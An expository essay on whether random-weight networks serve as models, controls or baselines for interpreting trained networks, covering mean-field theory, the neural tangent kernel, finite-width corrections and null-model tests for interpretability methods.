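# Random versus trained networks as the reference class for interpretability theory

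## What random networks are used for, and which kinds there are

An artificial neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry; the numbers that come out are that layer's activations. The plainest design is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define in essentially this form:

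M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ( W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ( W⁽¹⁾ x ) … )

Here x is the input, the W's are the weight matrices, L is the number of hidden layers and φ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Before training starts, researchers usually set every entry of a network's weight matrices at random, a step called initialisation. For a ReLU network n units wide, a standard recipe is to draw the entries independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on its data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in this procedure is hidden, because researchers choose the architecture, the data, the task and the learning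 rule, and can record every weight along the way. But these ingredients interact in a way too complicated to follow.

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by looking inside it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild activations from a few active units, called latents. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for a specific behaviour.

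All of this concerns trained networks, but much of what mathematicians can prove concerns random-weight networks, whose weights are drawn from a fixed distribution. This is because sums of many independent random numbers can be analyzed mathematically and trained weights mostly can't. Whether we can learn anything about a trained network from such a theorem depends on what the random network stands in for. A reference class is the set of networks with which we compare a given network when we call something about it typical or surprising. Choosing one is a substantive decision. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) observes that a researcher who studies a phenomenon across many random seeds has already decided that the details of each seed are noise.

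### Model, control, expectation

Theorists use random networks as a model of trained ones, starting from the fact that very wide random networks are simple. Each unit sums many independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem the outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution across draws of the weights. Drawing a random network then amounts to drawing a function from a Gaussian process whose covariances depend only on the architecture and the initialisation (Huang and Deng, 2026, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*).

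Training enters through a linear approximation. Write θ₀ for the initial weights and θ for the current ones. If the weights move very little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights, taken at initialisation. Everything on the right except θ belongs to the random network. In this lazy regime a calculation about random weights really is a calculation about the trained network, and theorists can predict its test error in some detail. The price is that the internal representations barely change, so there is no feature learning. Simon and colleagues count this as a serious defect, since linearised networks often appear to need far more data than real ones do. They also cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models (further training of a model that has already learned a great deal) happens close to the linear regime.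 That is a narrower claim than it may sound: the "initial" weights in that case are the weights of a trained model, so the result lends no support to treating the model as random.

A random network can also serve as a control, or null model. It should resemble the trained network in everything except the learning, so that a researcher can run the same method on both and see what results the method gives when nothing has been learned. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve differential equations, explains that a control is needed because a high probe score shows that a concept is present in the activations, but not that training put it there. A network with random weights also computes many smooth functions of its input.

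The procedure is ordinary statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and a standard analysis found "responsive" voxels. Its proposed test runs the method on B null networks, counts how many score at least as high as the trained one, and computes

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

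With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so 20 controls are enough for a test at the conventional 5% level. For this test, the null networks only need to lack what the method is meant to detect, and they don't need to predict anything.

Random networks also provide a baseline for judging whether a network's behaviour is surprising. The clearest statement of this use is in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of network behaviour. The post starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would look for the reason. ARC considers a trained network's loss a similar surprise because it is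 far lower than a random network's. A later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the idea to estimation and argues that if a network lies many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, there must be some structural reason.

For this purpose, the property in question must be rare among the random objects used as the reference, which rules out some kinds. ARC first tried ordinary random Boolean circuits, built from logic gates, but gave them up partly because very deep ones mostly compute a constant, so it is unsurprising when one always outputs 1. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) analyses a related problem with deep random ReLU networks, whose outputs on different inputs become more correlated as depth increases.

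A random network can be a useful control but a poor model of a trained network, and people easily confuse these uses. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with Gaussian noise that matched the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Common measures of SAE quality often came out similar on the randomized and trained models. The randomized network worked as a control because it showed that these scores don't prove a network has learned anything. It fails as a model of the trained network because its loss is very poor and it can't predict text. Concluding from the similar scores that trained transformers are "basically random inside" would mistake the control for a model.

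### Averaging over weights and averaging over inputs

A second way to misread a theorem about random networks is to mistake what it averages over. The average can be over networks for a fixed input or over inputs for a fixed network, and two neurons are enough to show the difference.

Let the input be a single number x, and let the network be

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x),

with all four weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Fix x and average over the weights. The mean output is 0 for every x, because v₁ and v₂ are as often negative as positive. The mean of the squared output is x². The outputs at x = 1 and x = −1 are uncorrelated, since no neuron of this kind is active at both. This is the sort of fact that random-network theory delivers, and all of it is correct.

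Two networks, A and B, can share the weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = 1 but differ in v₂. In network A, v₂ = 1, so the network computes the absolute value, f(x) = |x|. In network B, v₂ = −1, so the network copies its input, f(x) = x. The squared output is still exactly x² in both, equal to the average over the weights, and corresponding weights have the same magnitude.

Averaging over inputs separates them. If x is itself a standard Gaussian, the mean of ReLU(wx) is |w|/√(2π), so a fixed network has the average output

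(v₁|w₁| + v₂|w₂|) / √(2π).

This is about 0.80 for network A and 0 for network B. The theory of the weight average also gives the standard deviation of this number across random networks, which is 1/√π, or about 0.56. It cannot give the value for a particular network that somebody has built, which is what interpretability studies. Finding that value requires looking at the network's weights.

Physicists call an average quenched if it holds the random weights frozen, and annealed if it treats them as changing along with everything else. Substituting one for the other can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose some quantity Z equals e^(−2N) in nearly every system of size N, but equals 1 in a fraction e^(−N) of them. The mean of Z is then about e^(−N), and it comes almost entirely from the rare systems. So −(log Z)/N is 2 for a typical system, but about 1 if Z is averaged before taking the logarithm.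 *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) gets these two values in a worked example, and warns that rare, large fluctuations can easily dominate an annealed average.

For a coarse property of a large random network, the average over weights can be a decent guide to the individual network. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that repeatedly feed their activations back through the same weights, and how far those weights can be scaled up before the activity turns chaotic. Its prediction comes from an annealed theory, which averages over random draws of the weights. In simulations with one fixed draw, the transition points scattered around the predicted value, and they scattered less in larger networks. But this agreement depends on the property being coarse and the weights being a random draw. A trained network's weights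 are not a random draw, and interpretability questions are usually about finer properties.

Wu and colleagues note that the literature on wide random networks deals almost exclusively with the average over weights. Their own method instead takes the weights of one network and estimates that network's mean output over Gaussian inputs, the quantity computed above for A and B. But their theorem bounds the squared error averaged over random initialisations, and they say they have good guarantees only for networks at initialisation. A reader of such a theorem therefore has to check both which average the estimated quantity involves and which networks the guarantee covers, because a method that estimates a single network's output may have no guarantee for a trained network.

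### The kinds of random reference

A random network can be built in many ways, which differ in how much of the trained network they keep. Anything the two networks share cannot explain a difference between them, so each kind of random network supports a different conclusion. In the table, embeddings are the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens (words or pieces of words), and a layer's sparsity is the share of its weights that equal zero.

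| Reference | What it holds fixed | What a difference from the trained network can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture and the distribution of starting weights | Training changed the result, perhaps only by changing the size of the weights |
| Re-randomised, matched mean and variance | Architecture; mean and variance of each weight matrix | The result depends on more than the overall scale of the weights |
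| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | As above, plus the learned token vectors | The layers after the embeddings contribute something learned |
| Shuffled weights | The exact set of weights in each layer, hence also its sparsity | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Trained network fed random embeddings | All the trained weights after the embeddings | The result depends on structure in the input; it is no test of learning |
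| Network trained on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs, overall mix of labels, training procedure | The result depends on the true relation between inputs and labels, and not on optimisation alone |
| Random Boolean or reversible circuits | Size, gate types and wiring rule; nothing from any trained network | How improbable a property would be by chance, if the circuits are a fair comparison for the network |
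| Random networks selected for fitting the data | Architecture, distribution of starting weights, fit to the training data | Gradient training favours some solutions over others that fit equally well |

A freshly initialised network is the easiest random network to produce but the weakest baseline, because training changes the size of the weights as well as their content. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised models were closer to trained models on SAE measures than freshly initialised models were, and they suspect that weight size is the reason. A gap between a trained network and its own initialisation may therefore be due to weight size. Comparing the trained network with a re-randomised one rules out this explanation but not every other, because Gaussian noise with the same variance as the trained matrix lacks any heavy tails or exact zeros that matrix had.

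Shuffling a trained network's weights within each layer keeps their values and changes only their arrangement. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) compares trained image classifiers with both fresh initialisations and shuffled copies, to test whether their neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside the group and weak ones outside. Small convolutional networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero, divided into clusters more cleanly than they had at initialisation, but the penalty did not make them more clusterable relative to shuffles of the same weights. A layer with a few large weights and many tiny ones is easier to divide into groups however the weights are arranged, so part of what looked like learned organisation was a by-product of uneven weights. The large ImageNet classifiers in the same study were reliably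 more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffles.

Even early in training, most of what a network has learned lies in the arrangement of its weights. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020), researchers shuffled weights within layers after 500 and after 2,000 training steps, and performance fell to no better than that of the original initialisation. Reordering whole hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, however, leaves the network's function unchanged, so it isn't a null model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a study in which the AI model Claude tries to interpret small networks from their weights, uses such reorderings to check whether an interpretation stays the same, as a faithful one should when the function hasn't changed.

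Another control keeps the trained weights and randomizes the token embeddings. Heap and colleagues fed the trained network a new Gaussian vector for each occurrence of each token, so no token had a consistent representation. They expected automated explanations of the latents to score at chance level, and the scores were close to it. This shows that the scoring procedure doesn't give high scores to everything, which matters when interpreting similar scores for trained and random models.

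"Shuffled labels" can mean two things. One can shuffle the labels and retrain the whole network, which gives a network optimised without any real pattern to learn. Or one can leave the network as it is and shuffle only the labels given to the probe. The second takes far less compute, but it tests only whether the probe has found some relation between activations and labels, and that test can be very easy to pass. For the equation-solving networks in *PhysSAE*, shuffling a concept's values across the grid of points destroyed their smoothness, and every concept tested beat the shuffled version by more than five standard deviations. *PhysSAE* instead used untrained networks together with networks trained on other equations, and required a score above the 95th percentile of that set. A network trained on another task is hardly random, but it is the right comparison for testing whether a representation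 is specific to this task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds networks with a single block re-initialised, random rotations of the activations, and checkpoints from partway through training. It insists that researchers report which null they used, because comparisons with different nulls answer different questions.

The last two rows of the table differ most in how much they share with a trained network. Random circuits share nothing with one, but they are easy to analyse mathematically. Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits, whose gates can all be run backwards, behave like random permutations, which makes it easy to work out the odds of a given property. Selected networks come as close to trained ones as a random reference can. They are obtained by drawing networks from the initialisation repeatedly and keeping only those that happen to fit the training data.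 In statistical terms, the initialisation is a prior over functions and the selected networks are a sample from the posterior. For infinitely wide networks, no sampling is needed, because the Gaussian-process description that Huang and Deng review gives the posterior in closed form. Comparing this posterior with networks trained by gradient descent could in principle show what the training procedure adds beyond fitting the data. However, the closed form applies to the infinite-width limit, where in its basic version the features do not adapt to the data, much as in the lazy regime. If a real trained network departs from it, the reason may therefore be gradient descent or the network's finite width.

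## Calculating what a random network does

For a very wide random network, the distribution of outputs over draws of the weights depends on the size of an input's signal at each layer and the correlation between two inputs' signals. Mean-field theory describes how these quantities change from one layer to the next. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, and doing so makes it easier to see which steps would fail for a trained network.

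### Why pre-activations become Gaussian

A unit adds up what it receives and then applies the nonlinear function φ. The sum is the unit's pre-activation:

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ aⱼ

Here the aⱼ are the n activations of the layer below, and bᵢ is the unit's constant bias. Let the weights be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and the biases independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ_b². The standard initialization for ReLU networks uses σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.

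Suppose we hold the layer below fixed and redraw only this layer's weights and biases. The pre-activation is then a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with variance

σ_w² · (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼ² + σ_b².

The average of the aⱼ² in the layer below still varies from draw to draw, but it is taken over n units, so it converges to a fixed value as n grows. In that limit, the pre-activation is Gaussian and the units of a layer are independent of each other. The same reasoning applies to several inputs at once, which gives the Gaussian process that the lazy regime starts from. If the weights come from another distribution with the same variance, the central limit theorem gives the same result.

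Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, credit the argument for one hidden layer to Radford Neal (1994) and extend it to any depth by induction. They let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer receives input that is already Gaussian. They also give a second derivation that doesn't depend on this order.

They also tested how accurate the random network could be without gradient training. Conditioning the Gaussian process on 45,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, gave 55.7% accuracy on new images, while the best fully connected ReLU network they trained reached 53.1%. So on this task, being able to learn features gave their trained networks no visible advantage. This result covers only fully connected networks on small images in 2017, and both scores are low for this dataset, so it is weak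 evidence about architectures that do learn useful features.

### The size of the signal

Write q for the variance of a pre-activation. Averaging over the Gaussian in one layer gives the variance in the next:

q_new = σ_w² · E[ φ(√q · z)² ] + σ_b², with z a standard Gaussian.

ReLU sets half of the Gaussian to zero, which halves the mean square, so without biases q_new = (σ_w²/2) · q. With σ_w² = 2 the variance stays the same from layer to layer, which is why the standard recipe contains a 2. After 20 layers, the variance falls to about 0.3% of its original value with σ_w² = 1.5 and grows more than 3,000-fold with σ_w² = 3.

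Tanh, an S-shaped function, behaves differently because its output stays between −1 and 1 however large the input. The variance moves towards a fixed point whatever its starting value. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found that the variance often reaches this point within four layers. Individual simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer followed the predicted curve closely, so the average over weights again predicts this coarse quantity well for a single network.

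### The correlation map

Now take two inputs whose pre-activations have the same variance q and correlation k. After one more layer their correlation is

C(k) = ( σ_w² · E[ φ(u) φ(v) ] + σ_b² ) / q_new,

where u and v are Gaussians with variance q and correlation k. Applying C again and again tells us how similar two inputs look to the network at any depth. For ReLU with the standard recipe the average has a closed form:

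C(k) = [ √(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k) ] / π.

If the inputs are unrelated, k = 0 and C(0) = 1/π, or about 0.32. One layer makes them more similar, although nothing in the weights connects them. This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative, and two lists of non-negative numbers have a positive dot product on average, even when the numbers are independent.

We can remove this effect by subtracting the average output of ReLU under a standard Gaussian, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If we also reset the weight variance so that q stays at 1, the map becomes

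C(k) = [ √(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k) − 1 ] / (π − 1).

Unrelated inputs now stay unrelated, since C(0) = 0, and inputs that start out similar drift apart.

| Times the map is applied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, unrelated inputs | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Shifted ReLU, similar inputs | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

In the ReLU network, the correlation approaches 1 as depth increases. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) shows that the difference between the correlation and 1 shrinks like one over the depth squared, so doubling an already large depth cuts it to about a quarter. A very deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length.

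Correlations between a random network's outputs strongly affect what counts as a coincidence. Suppose we feed 20 unrelated inputs to a random network and every output is negative. If the outputs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. But in a wide ReLU network with two hidden layers, the outputs have pairwise correlations of about 0.49. For 20 Gaussians with pairwise correlations of exactly one half, the chance that all are negative is 1 in 21, so this result would be fairly ordinary for such a network.

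### Order, chaos and the line between them

C(1) is always 1 in a network without added noise, because identical inputs stay identical. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point, which Poole and colleagues call χ₁:

χ₁ = σ_w² · E[ φ′(√q\* · z)² ],

where q\* is the value at which the variance has settled and φ′ is the derivative of φ. We can think of χ₁ as a stretch factor, the amount by which one layer typically multiplies the squared size of a small disturbance.

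If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where small differences between inputs shrink until all inputs look alike. Small differences grow in the chaotic phase, where χ₁ is above 1. For tanh, large weights push a network towards chaos, and large biases push it towards order because every input receives the same biases. Without biases, the boundary is at σ_w² = 1. Poole and colleagues found that correlations typically take about 20 layers to settle, much longer than variances.

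Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used this picture to make a prediction about training. Away from the boundary, the correlation approaches its final value exponentially, over a characteristic number of layers called the depth scale. The depth scale is −1/log χ₁ in the ordered phase, about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ₁ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at the boundary. In networks deeper than a few depth scales, almost no information about how two inputs differ reaches the output, so training has little information to use.

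The mean square of the gradients used in training also changes by a factor of χ₁ at each layer on the way back from the output. Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 reduces it to about 0.003% of its starting value, and χ₁ = 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000. To derive this, Schoenholz and colleagues had to assume that the weights used on the way back are independent of those used on the way forward, although they are the same weights. Even so, gradients measured in random networks 240 layers deep and 300 units wide agreed well with the formula.

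They then trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The networks learned if they were at most about six depth scales deep, regardless of the dataset, training time or optimiser. They had no explanation for the number six. They also predicted that dropout, which switches off random units during training, would destroy the boundary even in tiny amounts. In their experiments, a dropout rate of 1% limited trainable depth to about 100 layers.

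This is probably the best example of a calculation about random weights that was useful for understanding trained networks. It worked because the question was whether training could get started, and a network is random at that point. The calculation gives no information about what the network will have learned by the end.

The original analysis covered fully connected networks with bounded activations, which excluded ReLU. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) lists later extensions to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks, and notes that all of them still require wide layers and independent, identically distributed weights. For ReLU with the standard recipe, the slope at 1 is exactly 1, so the network is on the boundary, which fits the slow drift in the table. For the shifted ReLU, the slope is π/(π − 1), or about 1.47, so the network is in the chaotic phase.

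### When the outputs become independent

Dunbar and Aaronson worked out exactly which activation functions make correlations disappear. They consider a wide network without biases, with inputs normalised to a standard length and weights scaled so that the variance stays at 1. No input may be a multiple of another. Their theorem is that if φ is nonlinear, the correlations between outputs decay to zero exponentially with depth if and only if

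E[ φ(z) ] = 0 for a standard Gaussian z.

Tanh satisfies this condition. ReLU and its smoother relative GELU don't, but either will after a shift. If the mean isn't zero, the correlations settle at some positive value instead.

The proof uses Hermite polynomials: 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on. They work for a Gaussian variable roughly as sine waves do for a sound, so that we can write φ as a sum of them with coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. For two Gaussians with correlation k, the average product of two different Hermite polynomials is zero, and the average product of the m-th polynomial with itself is m! · kᵐ. All the cross terms drop out of the correlation map, which leaves

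C(k) = p₀ + p₁k + p₂k² + p₃k³ + …, with p_m = a_m² · m! / E[φ(z)²].

The p's are nonnegative and sum to 1. The constant term p₀ is the squared mean of φ divided by its mean square, so zero correlation is a fixed point exactly when the mean is zero. Between 0 and 1 the curve bends upwards for any φ that isn't a straight line, so it crosses the diagonal at most once before meeting it at k = 1. If that crossing is at zero, the slope there is p₁, which is less than 1, so small correlations shrink at every layer as they are multiplied by p₁.

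For ReLU, the series begins 0.318 + 0.5k + 0.159k². Shifting the function to mean zero removes the constant and scales up the rest, giving 0.733k + 0.233k² plus some small terms. So deep in a shifted ReLU network, each layer removes a little over a quarter of the remaining correlation.

Dunbar and Aaronson call their settings "critical" only in the sense that the variance stays constant. In the terms of Poole and colleagues, their networks are chaotic. When the mean is zero, p₀ vanishes, and the slope at k = 1 is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, which must exceed 1 unless φ is linear. For tanh, their scaling requires σ_w² of about 2.5, well above the boundary value of 1. Making the outputs independent therefore also makes the gradients grow. In a shifted ReLU network, where the slope is 1.47, the mean square of the gradients increases roughly 100,000-fold over 30 layers. Very deep networks of this kind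 come close to random functions, but they would be hard to train.

The theorem also requires very wide networks. The correlations fall exponentially with depth, but the Gaussian description itself has an error of order 1/n, where n is the width, and more depth doesn't remove it. For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with depth to make this error as small as the correlations. For the shifted ReLU, requiring 1/n to be no larger than 0.733 raised to the power of the depth gives a rough lower limit on the width of about 11,000 at 30 layers and more than 100 million at 60. A network of reasonable width can therefore have a depth proportional only to the logarithm of its width, and its outputs are then only polynomially close to independent, while those of random reversible circuits of similar size are exponentially close. Dunbar and Aaronson still prefer neural networks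 as a test case for whether rare behaviour must have an explanation, because neural networks are closer to what interpretability is about.

### What finite width changes

The width requirement comes from corrections that Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin develop with methods from physics in their monograph *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). At finite width, the average of the aⱼ² in a layer still varies from draw to draw, with a variance of order 1/n. This variation carries into the next layer, which adds its own, so after L layers the total variance is of order L/n. Whether the Gaussian picture holds therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width.

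Cumulants are a convenient way to measure how far a network's output distribution is from Gaussian. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and all higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. Hanin proves that in a random network of fixed depth and width n, the odd cumulants are zero, the fourth is of order 1/n, the sixth is of order 1/n², and so on. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers and small L/n, his formula implies that the excess kurtosis (the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance) is about 15L/n. With ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, that is 0.15, which means large outputs are slightly more common than under a Gaussian. For tanh at its critical setting, the excess kurtosis is only about 2L/n.

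When a network's depth L is comparable to its width n, the average over weights no longer describes a typical network. Hanin reviews the result for ReLU networks in the limit where L and n both grow with L/n fixed. The output on a given input is then a Gaussian multiplied by a separate random scale with a log-normal distribution. From the median of this distribution, we calculate that the squared scale of a typical network is e^(−2.5L/n) times the average. That is 78% of the average at L/n = 0.1 and 8% at L/n = 1, where half of all networks have a squared scale less than a twelfth of the average. A few networks with enormous outputs raise the average. This is again the gap between annealed and typical values, here in an ordinary ReLU network. The mean-field variance doesn't reveal the gap because it remains exactly right as an average.

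*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* sorts networks into three groups by the ratio of depth to width, L/n. As L/n goes to zero, the units stop interacting and the infinite-width theory is accurate. When L/n is small but not negligible, the first correction to that theory should be enough, and the monograph places most networks of practical use in this group. When L/n is large, individual networks differ so much that no simple description covers them.

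The infinite-width limit that the monograph studies has no feature learning, and representations begin to change only when the corrections of order 1/n are included. These corrections are therefore what we most want to know about in trained networks, even though they look like a small error in the theory of random ones.

### Random networks are not random functions

Drawing a network's weights at random gives a much smoother function than picking a function completely at random, where the values at neighbouring points would be unrelated. Even the shifted ReLU networks, whose outputs eventually become independent, need many layers to separate similar inputs. Two inputs with correlation 0.999 still have a correlation of about 0.96 after ten layers, and it falls to one half only after about 20.

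In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured this smoothness in many architectures. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs and scored the resulting pattern for complexity. One score measures how much of the pattern consists of high frequencies, another uses polynomials instead of waves, and another measures how poorly the pattern compresses. The scores agreed closely. Earlier studies, including work by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and co-workers, had found that random networks are biased towards simple functions, but most of them covered a narrower range of networks and measured only compressibility.

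Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, at every depth and weight size that they tried. ReLU networks can represent complicated functions, but only with finely adjusted weights that random drawing almost never produces. Random networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, but not ReLU, computed much more complex functions as they got deeper or their weights got larger.

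The correlation map C explains much of why larger weights affect ReLU and tanh networks differently. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by ten only changes the output by a constant factor, so C stays the same and the network can't become chaotic. With tanh, larger weights raise the slope of C at 1, so nearby inputs separate faster.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity very low for all activation functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard mean and variance, removed the effect of weight size on complexity. Multiplying activations with one another, as attention does in transformers, raised complexity, while the network's width had no effect on it.

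Some of these results carry over to language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2 models with freshly drawn random weights, always choosing the most likely next token. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and changing the activation function affected their complexity much as it had in the small networks. So a language model's tendency to produce simple, repetitive text is not by itself evidence that it learned that tendency from data.

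They also built a network with no preference for low frequencies by making its weights the coefficients of a sum of waves. With random weights, it produces something like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it generalised so badly that they call it practically useless. Simplicity is therefore a property of particular architectures, and people presumably settled on those architectures because they work.

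Teney and colleagues found that the complexity of a random network was associated with what the same architecture learned. They trained networks on an arithmetic task whose correct answer alternates faster or slower depending on a setting. On the fast versions, ReLU networks could fit the training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved every version, after the researchers tuned a constant factor in front of the activation to make the untrained network more complex.

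Another of their experiments suggests that the starting weights don't determine the result. They started gradient descent from weights that already represented a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and didn't get complex solutions. More likely, the architecture shapes both the random network and the trained one. If so, a finding about random networks is most likely to carry over to trained ones when it depends on the architecture and not on the distribution of the weights. Their evidence comes mostly from small networks and simple tasks, though, and they stress that gradient descent may add biases of its own.

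### What training breaks first

The mean-field calculation needs every weight to be independent of the other weights and of the activations that it multiplies. Training violates this at the first step. For a single example, gradient descent changes the weight from unit j to unit i by

ΔWᵢⱼ = −η · δᵢ · aⱼ,

where η is the step size and δᵢ measures how the loss responds to the pre-activation of unit i. The change contains aⱼ, the very activation that the weight is going to multiply.

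Along with independence, training breaks the assumptions that the weights average zero and that the weight matrix has no preferred directions. ReLU activations are never negative, so a gradient step on one example raises or lowers all of a unit's incoming weights together, except those whose activation is zero, and their average is then no longer zero. Rotating the activations before they reach a matrix of independent Gaussian weights makes no statistical difference, but a gradient step adds a matrix that responds only to activations resembling the training example's, which makes the direction of those activations special.

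A small change to a random network's weights can shift its pre-activations substantially. In a random ReLU layer, the n contributions to a pre-activation have random signs and mostly cancel, whereas the effects of weight changes proportional to the activations all add up. Under the standard initialization, such a change can shift a pre-activation by one standard deviation while altering the incoming weights by only 1/√n of their typical size. With 1,000 units that is about 3%, which would hardly show in a histogram of the weights.

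## Checking whether training has left the random-weight theory behind

The scale of a network's output and the learning rate mostly determine whether training substantially shifts its pre-activations. Depending on these two settings, random-weight theory can still describe the network when training ends or stop describing it after a single step.

### Regression on random features

The easiest way to stay within random-weight theory is to train only the last layer. In a network with one hidden layer,

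f(x) = u₁ φ(w₁·x) + … + uₙ φ(wₙ·x),

we can draw the w's at random, never touch them again, and fit only the u's. Each φ(wⱼ·x) is then a random feature of the input. Since f is linear in the u's, fitting it is ordinary linear regression.

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) introduced this kind of regression to save computing time. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts by weighting the training examples by their similarity to the new input. With many examples, the table of all pairwise similarities becomes very large. Rahimi and Recht replaced it with sines and cosines of the input along D random directions, chosen so that the dot product of two inputs' features equals k on average. For any one pair, the chance that the dot product differs from k by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2), so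 with 1,000 directions it is within 0.1 of k at least 98% of the time.

A model can predict well without learning any features. On 32,000 census records, a model using 500 random directions as features had an error of 14.9% after nine seconds of training, while an exact kernel method took seven minutes to reach 15.1%. On a larger dataset about forest cover, the same type of feature gave an error of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method, but features built from random grids matched the exact method.

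A model that fits labels with a weighted sum of random features can hardly use a feature even when it computes exactly the right answer. Suppose there are N training examples with labels +1 or −1, and a fraction p of the features happen to match every label while the rest are coin flips. With a very large number of features, gradient descent from zero gives each one a coefficient proportional to its dot product with the labels. Each feature's contribution to the fit is then proportional to the square of that dot product, which is N² for a perfect feature and N on average for a coin flip. In total, the perfect features and the coin flips contribute in the ratio pN to 1 − p. If one feature in a million is perfect and there are 10,000 examples, the perfect ones supply about 1% of the fit. Pruning, which keeps some random units and deletes others, could in principle pick out a perfect one.

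### The tangent kernel

Ordinary training changes every layer. In the lazy regime, the linear approximation around the initial weights θ₀ turns this into a regression as well. It has one feature for each weight, namely the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The matching kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the neural tangent kernel. If the loss is half the squared error, one small gradient step changes the output at x by

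Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) ( f(xᵢ) − yᵢ ).

In other words, K measures how far correcting the answer on one input moves the answer on another.

Jacot and colleagues proved that in an infinitely wide, fully connected network, K at initialisation depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variances of the weights and biases, not on the random draw. We can calculate it layer by layer with the same kind of Gaussian averages used for the correlation map. They also proved that K stays constant during training over any fixed length of time, so we can predict the whole course of training from a calculation about random weights. With squared error, the error splits into independent components, one for each eigenvector of K, and each shrinks exponentially at a rate given by its eigenvalue.

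The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where the v's and the entries of the w's start out with variance 1. Training has n units to work with. To raise the output by 1, it's enough for each unit to raise its own contribution by 1/n. Because of the factor 1/√n in front, each pre-activation only has to move by roughly 1/√n, or about 1% with 10,000 units. The slope φ′ at each unit then hardly changes, so the gradient hardly changes and the linear approximation stays accurate. As n grows, the error goes to zero.

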